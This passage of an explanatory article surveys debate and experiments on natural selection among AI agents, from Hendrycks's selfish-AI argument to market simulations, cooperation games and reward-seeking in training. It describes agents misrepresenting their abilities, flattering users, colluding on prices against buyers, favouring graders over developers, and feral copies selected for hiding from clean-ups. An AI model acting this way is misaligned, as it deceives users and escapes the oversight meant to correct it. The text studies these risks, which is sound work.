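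Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that selection continues after release. A company may choose its models for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Each stage can bring back traits that the company removed.

Boudry acknowledges the harm but denies that it comes from blind evolution. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive because they wanted profits. In his view, calling the cigarettes selfish would add nothing to this explanation, just as it would add nothing for the genes of cocker spaniels. But his objection concerns only how to explain the harm and does not make it less likely. People who worry about addictive or manipulative AI have no reason to feel reassured because somebody chose it.

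### Hendrycks's answer

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. In an appendix to his 2023 paper, he argues that artificial selection does not easily stop natural selection. He cites hidden selfishness, less scrupulous rivals, and the difficulty of changing a system that people have come to depend on, just as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

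Hendrycks's most ambitious claim is that competition often leaves people little choice about which AI systems to select, whatever they would ideally prefer. A manager may formally decide which agent to buy, but may lose the business by picking a less competitive one. On this view, he says, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Human involvement is not enough by itself to make AI systems safe, because competition also selects among the people who choose which systems to copy. Like breeders, developers who refuse to supply what the market rewards will become rarer. But what the market rewards depends on the buyers. Competition among airlines, for example, pushed them towards safety.

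Boudry and Friederich object that an agent that hides its selfishness during selection must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but selection only ever explains how a trait spreads, and a slight selfish tendency could appear by accident in training. They respond that a Darwinian account would then need the tendency to grow over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

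### Deception that pays

Boudry thinks the deception researchers see in language models is mostly imitation. The models learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a story calls for it. In *What Does AI Want?* he compares them with a moth whose wing pattern fools predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but moths with better patterns leave more offspring. He says a deployed language model is different because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

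The last claim is doubtful. Developers decide what to keep partly by how people respond, and a model that wins approval by flattering its users, as Boudry acknowledges some do, spreads as a result. *Reply to Boudry* also argues that where deception comes from matters little if it gives a system leverage over people, which might help the system gain the ability to copy itself.

Harris uses a mathematical model to show when deception would spread. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. People therefore control selection, since they can decline to run a successor, but they don't control variation.

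Suppose that people rate programs by how useful they seem, and that each program's fitness equals its rating. An honest program has a usefulness of 10 and is rated 10, while a deceptive one has a usefulness of 9 but is rated 12. The deceptive program's descendants then gain on the honest one's by a factor of 1.2 per generation, growing from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations. The programs' average usefulness falls even as their average rating rises. If fitness instead equaled usefulness as measured by an objective test, the honest program would have a fitness of 10 and the deceptive one 9, so the honest program would spread.

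Harris's model also explains why choosing the best system in each generation may not give people the future they expect. Suppose that program X has a fitness of 5 but designs successors with a fitness of only 1, and program Y has a fitness of 2 but designs successors with a fitness of 3. Beginning with one of each, the two lineages grow as follows:

| Generation | Descendants of X | Descendants of Y |
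|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 |

Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's line of descendants its lineage exponent. Since nobody can test successors that don't yet exist, a developer comparing X and Y could easily choose the wrong one. Fitness doesn't always rise over time, because a good program may design worse ones. But it approaches the highest level any program can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy of itself, which keeps good designs from being lost.

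Human welfare can suffer even when fitness is at its highest. Harris finds that the outcome can be catastrophic if welfare is only partly tied to fitness and has no lower limit. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and does not let them adjust their designs to how people behave, so it probably understates what a strategic system could do.

### Borderline cases

Asking whether a system is domesticated or feral combines several questions, and the answers can differ:

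| | Who creates variants | Who makes copies | What determines which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Chance, through mutation and mating | The dogs, when breeders allow it | Breeders' preferences |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | The system itself | Coding tests that researchers chose |
| Open-weight models | Thousands of users | Users | What users want to run |
| Engagement-driven products | Developers | The company | How long people keep using them |
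| Tierra | Chance, through copying errors | The programs | Speed of copying |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on coding problems. The agents also modify agents, so they can become better at making improvements. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry classes it as breeding, since researchers chose the tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

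Boudry is right if we judge by who sets the criteria. But the tests measure coding ability, not controllability, so the machine is also a clear example of breeding for one trait and accepting whatever comes with it. A researcher who wanted controllable agents would have to test for controllability too.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. People made the variants with disabled safeguards and chose to download them, but nobody can recall them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that open-weight AI is outside centralised control by design. These models still depend on someone wanting to run them, which a feral system would not.

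A product selected for engagement can evolve without anyone checking which traits are spreading. Suppose that a company tries ten versions of a chatbot's system prompt every week and automatically keeps the one whose users stay longest. After a year the surviving prompt is the result of 52 rounds of selection, and perhaps nobody has read it. If users stay longer with a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for leaving, that behavior will spread although the company never asked for it. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed just by keeping the animals they liked best. The company measures time spent because it wants profit, but knowing this does little to predict which traits will spread.

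A system could also copy itself while people set the standard it had to meet. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup (2026)* describes an experiment in which 32-byte programs evolved their own copying code while also evolving to solve tasks the researchers set. In a comparison version, the researchers' software copied the programs, so they no longer had to maintain copying code. Self-copying alone therefore does not show that people have lost control of selection, though it makes that control easier to lose.

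### If some systems went feral

AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and both sides expect feral systems to be hard to eradicate.

Imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a system are at large and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of those with the change, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again. The copies with the change make up 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. A developer who removes bad models from its own catalogue faces less of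 this problem, because the survivors multiply only if the developer copies them.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades, and neither has won for good, though some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. Parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He suggests that people would use domesticated AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

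The comparison with parasites holds only as long as feral systems need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a system that merely competes with people for resources could survive without them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that self-copying AI would eventually divert resources people need to survive. Boudry notes that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he answers that feral AI systems would face capable AI opponents, while the animals had no comparable allies. His case therefore depends on domesticated systems staying loyal and strong enough to oppose feral ones.

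The two sides disagree most about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the copying of AI systems. *Reply to Boudry* says the comparison was about foresight, since scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people and stricter rules could have reduced the risk. It also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Boudry answers that precaution carries risks of its own, citing countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

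Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose making the question of timing measurable by checking five things: whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, whether it can change its prompts, memories or tools, whether these persist in the copies, whether anything rewards some versions over others, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. They point to an agent that already rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. That agent has variation and persistence, but natural selection could act only if it also left copies that differed in how well they spread.

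## Experiments that put AI agents under selection

Natural selection requires copying, and researchers can supply it by building small populations of AI agents in which successful agents have more successors. To show that selection changed the agents' behaviour, such an experiment needs inheritance, selection and a control population. In the control population, new agents inherit altered prompts in the same way, but prompts survive at random.

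A control population without selection matters because the changes to the prompts aren't random. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the prompts, and its rewrites may keep shifting them in one direction, for example towards more careful or more generous instructions. In the terms of the Price equation, the control shows how much of a change comes from differences between parents and offspring.

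### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included all of these elements. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other it paid no fine, but was charged 1 unit for every token (word fragment) it wrote. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

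The control population had no money. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each of the three populations ten times, with these average results:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
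| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents could not have planned any of this, because they received no information about payments or bankruptcy, had no memory of earlier rounds and were never told whether their answers were right. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either.

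Bankruptcy drove the selection. Under the fines, an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. Under the token charge, an agent that writes 309 tokens also goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth. Surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations" under the fines and "Silence is mandatory" under the token charge. In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

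Accuracy also rose in the control population, from 38% to 67%, although nothing rewarded it. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or Claude may tend to add advice about careful reasoning when it rewrites a prompt. If it does, about half of the 57-point rise under the fines would have happened without selection. The collapse under the token charge is more convincing evidence of selection, because the rewriting seems to have worked against it.

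### Correlated traits and unpriced harm

Accuracy fell in the second market, although none of its rules were about accuracy. A language model makes more mistakes in long multiplication when it doesn't write out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Among the 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as strong without selection (0.78), so it comes from the model, not the market.

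Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait. Animal breeders know the effect well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts how in 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that selecting AI systems for ability will make them harder to control in the same way. The arithmetic market shows that a correlated trait can change drastically within 25 rounds, but Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation that researchers already understood. Their experiment doesn't address whether ability and evasiveness are correlated.

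Pilgrim and colleagues note that the terse, inaccurate agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish systems. The resemblance is only partial, because an agent's answers did not affect any other agent's balance, so no agent could cooperate or defect as in the donation game. The people harmed would be customers who relied on the answers, but the simulation had no customers, only a rule that paid 100 for any answer. Agents therefore paid nothing for this harm, as a factory may pay nothing for its pollution. When the researchers put a price on wrong answers, the same process favoured accurate agents.

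The experiment supports Hendrycks's premise that variation, inheritance and unequal copying are enough to change how AI systems behave, without the systems intending it. Humans also controlled the selection, since researchers wrote the rules and their software made the copies. A company that automatically replaced its least profitable agents would be selecting agents in much the same way, and might not check their accuracy at all.

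*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a simulation at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents could evolve to fight one another. The agents were much simpler than language models. Each had a small neural network that moved it around a grid in search of food and water, and agents that gathered more left more offspring, with random mutations. They had no goal and received no reward signal. When two agents fought, the winner took everything on the contested square. Whether fighting evolved depended partly on how well the agents could sense their surroundings. In small worlds, useful behaviours often appeared and then vanished by chance, while large worlds gave steadier results. The simulation supports the worry about uncontrolled selection, since fighting could evolve without anyone intending it, but it offers little guidance about products that people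 choose.

### Generosity that spread in one model and shrank in another

The agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) could help one another and knew the rules. The models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but a gap in the study's design led Pilgrim and colleagues to add their control population.

Each population had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half of the agents were donors and half recipients. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received twice as much. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could not repay its donor. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the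 six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran each model five times.

Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some minimum of initial generosity to become more cooperative, as in a stag hunt, but five runs are too few to establish this. Populations running on OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in every run. Those running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes improved and then collapsed.

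Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than they had without this option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The experiment had no control population without selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from how each model writes new strategies, regardless of which agents the researchers kept, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge.

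If the results are due to selection, they count against the idea that selection always favours selfishness, since generosity grew in one model and declined in another under the same survival rule. They also fit Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems could learn to cooperate with one another through reputation. The experiment had no human players, so it did not test whether the agents would have been as generous to people.

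### When language models write the strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a method from a 2025 study by Willis, Du and colleagues. The models wrote complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move during play, and a model from the same company turned the strategies into code. Each of four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt, giving 12 sets of 75 strategies.

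The strategies then competed in a Moran process with 12 players, four for each attitude. A player inherited only its attitude and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. Each run ended when one attitude had taken over. New attitudes could not arise, so without selection each of the three would take over in 33% of runs, its starting share, which serves as the baseline for comparison.

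The cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the 12 sets, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the set, which was always less than its starting share of 33%. When aggressive players started with eight of the 12 places, they took over in 12% to 65% of runs, again less than their starting share of 67%.

The payoffs explain why. With Axelrod's scoring, the strategies that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in response to the plainest prompt earned these averages per round:

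| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive strategy | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Cooperative strategy | 1.07 | 3.00 |

The cooperative strategies helped one another in every round but helped aggressive ones in only about 3% of rounds. In matches of 1,000 rounds, an aggressive strategy could exploit a cooperative one only briefly, if at all, like a constant defector facing tit-for-tat.

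Two changes made aggression more successful. When the researcher reversed 10% of moves at random, the aggressive attitude took over more often in all 12 sets. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive strategies earned almost as much as its cooperative ones. With these rewritten strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 59% of runs that started with eight aggressive players, up from 12%. The results count against the claim that selection favours selfish agents, but they also suggest that the outcome depends on how skilfully the selfish agents play.

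### A larger study with a gloomier result

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group when users put their own gain first. They had six models write 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each of three group games, including a public goods game in which contributions double.

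They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. The users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their choices, and the rest copied the model and attitude of other users, favoring the more successful ones. One copy in ten changed at random. They ran 100 simulations of each game at each group size. An exploitative choice became the most common in every simulation of the public goods game and of a game in which players must jointly prevent a disaster. Exploitation also prevailed in a game with a shared resource when the groups had 64 members. Most of the winning choices used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

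Collective behaviour won only in the shared-resource game with groups of four. Willis and colleagues attribute this partly to group selection. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about 6% of groups of four consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups do very well. A group of 64 would almost never be entirely collective.

The two studies seem to conflict, since Zúñiga Bolívar found newer models about as cooperative as their predecessors. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the difference comes from the selection process or the size of the population. But the games also differed:

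| | Zúñiga Bolívar | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players in each game | 2 | 4 or 64 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Who loses if a cooperator stops helping | The partner who defected | Everyone in the group |
| What users or players copy | An attitude | A model and an attitude |

A cooperator in a pair can refuse to help a defector without harming anyone else, but in a group it can only stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. The gain from defecting also grows with group size. In this public goods game, withholding 1 unit gains a player 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Reciprocity should therefore work well in Zúñiga Bolívar's matches and badly in large groups, even if the models are equally cooperative in both.

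The newer models may have done worse for the group partly because they did what their users asked. Among the older models, Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt asked for collective or exploitative behaviour, and a model that ignores an instruction to exploit others will look more cooperative than one that follows it. There were also exceptions among the reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 achieved good results in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation.

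Willis and colleagues provide the best support among these experiments for Hendrycks's claim that agents with looser limits outcompete stricter ones. The simulated users could choose the collective attitude, but competition pushed them away from it. However, these users cared only about their own payoffs, could see everybody else's, and switched models freely. Willis and colleagues point out that real users have brand loyalty and switching costs. The simulation also left out customers who would refuse to deal with an exploitative agent, and including them could change the result.

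### How the length of a relationship changes the winner

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models chose every move themselves. The main tournaments had 24 players, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed programs, including tit-for-tat. The models were told the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. After each of the first four phases, higher-scoring players got more copies in the next.

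These are the results for the more advanced pair of models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Rounds on average | Cooperation, Gemini | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Copies in last phase, Gemini | Copies in last phase, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

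With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the best reply only if the chance of another round is above two thirds. The first two tournaments met this condition, but the last did not. In the last, Gemini switched to defecting almost every time, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, which also starts by defecting.

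Another tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, gave each of the three models four copies, and set the chance of ending at 10%. All three cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be luck, though luck is a much less likely explanation for an increase from 2 to 16.

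These differences between companies have not held up consistently, so a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave. Zúñiga Bolívar also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more successful aggressive strategies than OpenAI's model did. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved quite differently from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in the donor game OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models.

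The tournaments support Hendrycks's claim that selection rewards selfish play, but only for cases where partners are unlikely to meet again. They also show that the same model can cooperate in a long relationship and defect in a short one. People who have only dealt with such an agent as regular customers might not know how it treats strangers.

### Agents that revise themselves or undergo retraining

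Some prominent evidence that competition makes AI agents deceptive comes from processes other than selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts, reflect on their performance and rewrite their own instructions. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which helped them win more contracts. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou further trained models to compete for an audience's approval. The models became better at winning approval, but also more likely to behave harmfully.

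Neither experiment selected agents from a population, as Pilgrim and colleagues did:

| | What changes | How a trait becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which agents exist | Successful agents leave more copies |
| Self-revision | An agent's own instructions | The agent keeps or strengthens what it thinks works |
| Training | The model's internal settings | The training algorithm makes well-scored outputs more likely |

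Under selection, a deceptive prompt has to appear before it can spread, and nobody needs to understand why it succeeds. An agent that revises itself can reason that exaggerating its skills would win contracts and immediately start doing it. Self-revision can therefore produce deception much faster, and may do so in a single agent with no rivals to replace. These studies support Hendrycks's premise that competition rewards dishonesty when buyers can't detect it, but their evidence for natural selection is indirect. If a market copied the agents that won the most contracts, the deceptive instructions would spread, but *Evolving Deception* did not include this copying.

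Rewriting an agent's instructions can also help it cooperate with other agents against people. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two agents selling in the same market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. In Hamilton's scheme, this is mutual benefit between the sellers, at the buyers' expense.

### Selection inside training

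Training a single model can also involve a kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model gives several answers to a question and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the model so that better-scored answers become more likely. Soubki and colleagues treat the model's possible answers as a population, in which an answer's share is its probability and its fitness is the factor by which a training step changes that probability.

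With these definitions, they derive the Price equation. If s is 1 for an answer that has some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and ω is the answer's fitness, then:

change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

For a trait visible in the text, such as agreeing with the user, the second term is zero, because a given answer has the trait no matter which version of the model wrote it. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user. If a training step makes those answers 1.3 times as likely on average and the others 0.8 times as likely, the share rises to 0.4 × 1.3, or 52%. The covariance is 0.12, which accounts for the whole change.

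A trait can spread even if the scoring doesn't reward it, as long as it is more common among the answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion.

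The researchers then gave the models suggestions that were always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models trained with less reliable suggestions, or with none, ended up with almost no tendency to follow them. The Price equation's estimate of the change was within about 3 percentage points of the measured change.

This hitchhiking is more troubling than that of floppy ears in foxes. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that struggles with arithmetic does better by following a suggestion that is right half the time. Training therefore rewarded agreement, although nobody had asked for it. Soubki and colleagues also note that the equation explains changes after they have happened and cannot forecast a whole training run. It supports the premise that traits can spread without anybody choosing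 them, but doesn't predict that the traits will be selfish.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a method called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not the developers intended it.

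A simple calculation shows why the variety of training tasks might matter. Suppose a habit becomes 1% more common relative to ordinary answers each time it earns a better score, and training has 1,000 steps. The model starts with a shortcut that works on only one task, which it uses once for every 10 ordinary answers, and it seeks reward once for every 10,000. If every step uses that task, both habits grow by a factor of about 21,000, and the shortcut remains 1,000 times as common. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut gets only ten steps and grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking earns a better score on all 100 tasks, so it still grows by a factor of 21,000 and ends up 19 times as common as the shortcut for any one task. An earlier mathematical model in *Physics of RL* has the same trade-off, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still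 win if training is more varied.

The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. The results could differ because the models were trained differently, so the o3 result may not apply to every model.

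Reward-seeking is also different from selfishness in Hendrycks's sense. Reinforcement learning makes certain answers more likely, but it doesn't make copies of the model. A reward-seeking model spreads only if people deploy it or build on it, perhaps because it scored well on their tests. If they do, they select a trait that makes the model behave best when it expects someone to grade it.

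## What AI agents do when they compete for shared resources

Selection can only spread a behaviour that some agent already shows. Researchers can find out which behaviours agents show by putting them in a social dilemma, where each participant gains by taking more or contributing less, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. The donation game and the herders' shared pasture are both social dilemmas.

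Most of these experiments run a fixed set of agents and do not copy the successful ones, so they show how a population would behave at the start but not how selection would change it. The initial share of cooperators can decide the outcome of a stag hunt, but in the donation game with random partners, starting with more cooperators only delays the defectors' takeover.

### Fishing from the same lake

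*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The lake stays full if each agent takes 10 tons. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

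Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. Those models are long out of date, but the reason they failed still matters. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons each, when they could have caught 120 tons each over a year by holding back. Even a selfish agent would have held back if it cared about the whole year. The researchers blame the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches.

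In another experiment, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined groups of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested newer models in a harder version of the game. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game, and in some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, all the agents avoided starvation for 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them, although this difference could be due to chance given how many comparisons Rehm made.

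In another version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Almost every group failed, with or without laws. Agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom passed the proposal. When Rehm replayed one of these laws to voters, they approved it 8% of the time if a preview named the member who would be expelled, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would happen in a later round. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they would remove another member and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself.

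Inequality can also make a shared resource harder to sustain. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money close to its full size, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often when power was unequal.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The opposite problem is how much to contribute to a shared resource. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p.

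If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for the group only if p is above 1/2. At a risk of 10%, players who contribute nothing expect to keep 36.

Each group consisted of six copies of one model. The researchers first used an ordinary prompt that did not state the player's goal, and later a neutrally worded prompt that said only the player's own cash payoff mattered. These are the average payments per player:

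| | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Ordinary prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
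| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model except Grok paid almost the same amount at every risk above zero. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at a 90% risk and never at 10%. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk, which helped nobody, so fear of a loss cannot explain all of their payments. When the researchers asked them separately, three models could usually say which choice would earn more, but they still did not change what they paid. The models seem to pay an equal share more out of habit than in response to the stakes.

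Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of Qwen players reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini players always reached it, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games.

Suppose the risk is 90%, the five Gemini players pay 20 units each, and the Qwen player pays 18, so the pool stops at 118. Expected savings are then 2 units for each Gemini player and 2.2 for the Qwen player. By withholding its last payment, the Qwen player cuts its expected savings from 20 units to 2.2, but they are still the highest in its group.

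Huynh and colleagues then simulated selection by using the payoffs they had measured and letting agents copy others who earned more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, because groups of Gemini players kept far more than groups that included Qwen players. Selection switched from favouring Qwen to favouring Gemini at a population of seven or eight.

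The same effect made weak altruism lose in a population of two. A company that keeps whichever agent does best within one team is selecting from a very small population, and may end up with the agent that let the team down.

### Choices in high-stakes stories

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks, each with the payoffs of one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. The researchers had 15 models play both sides.

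The two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. They did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of the stag hunts and 77% of the games of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved joint cooperation 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Selection among these models would have a lot of variation to act on.

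When different models played each other, the share of best outcomes was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Each scenario was a single decision, so a cooperative model could not refuse help in a later round.

The researchers also tested five ways to improve the outcomes. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 points. Contracts helped much less, and in the games of chicken they backfired. Models that learned the other side had agreed to give way often pressed on, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

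### One agent for each user

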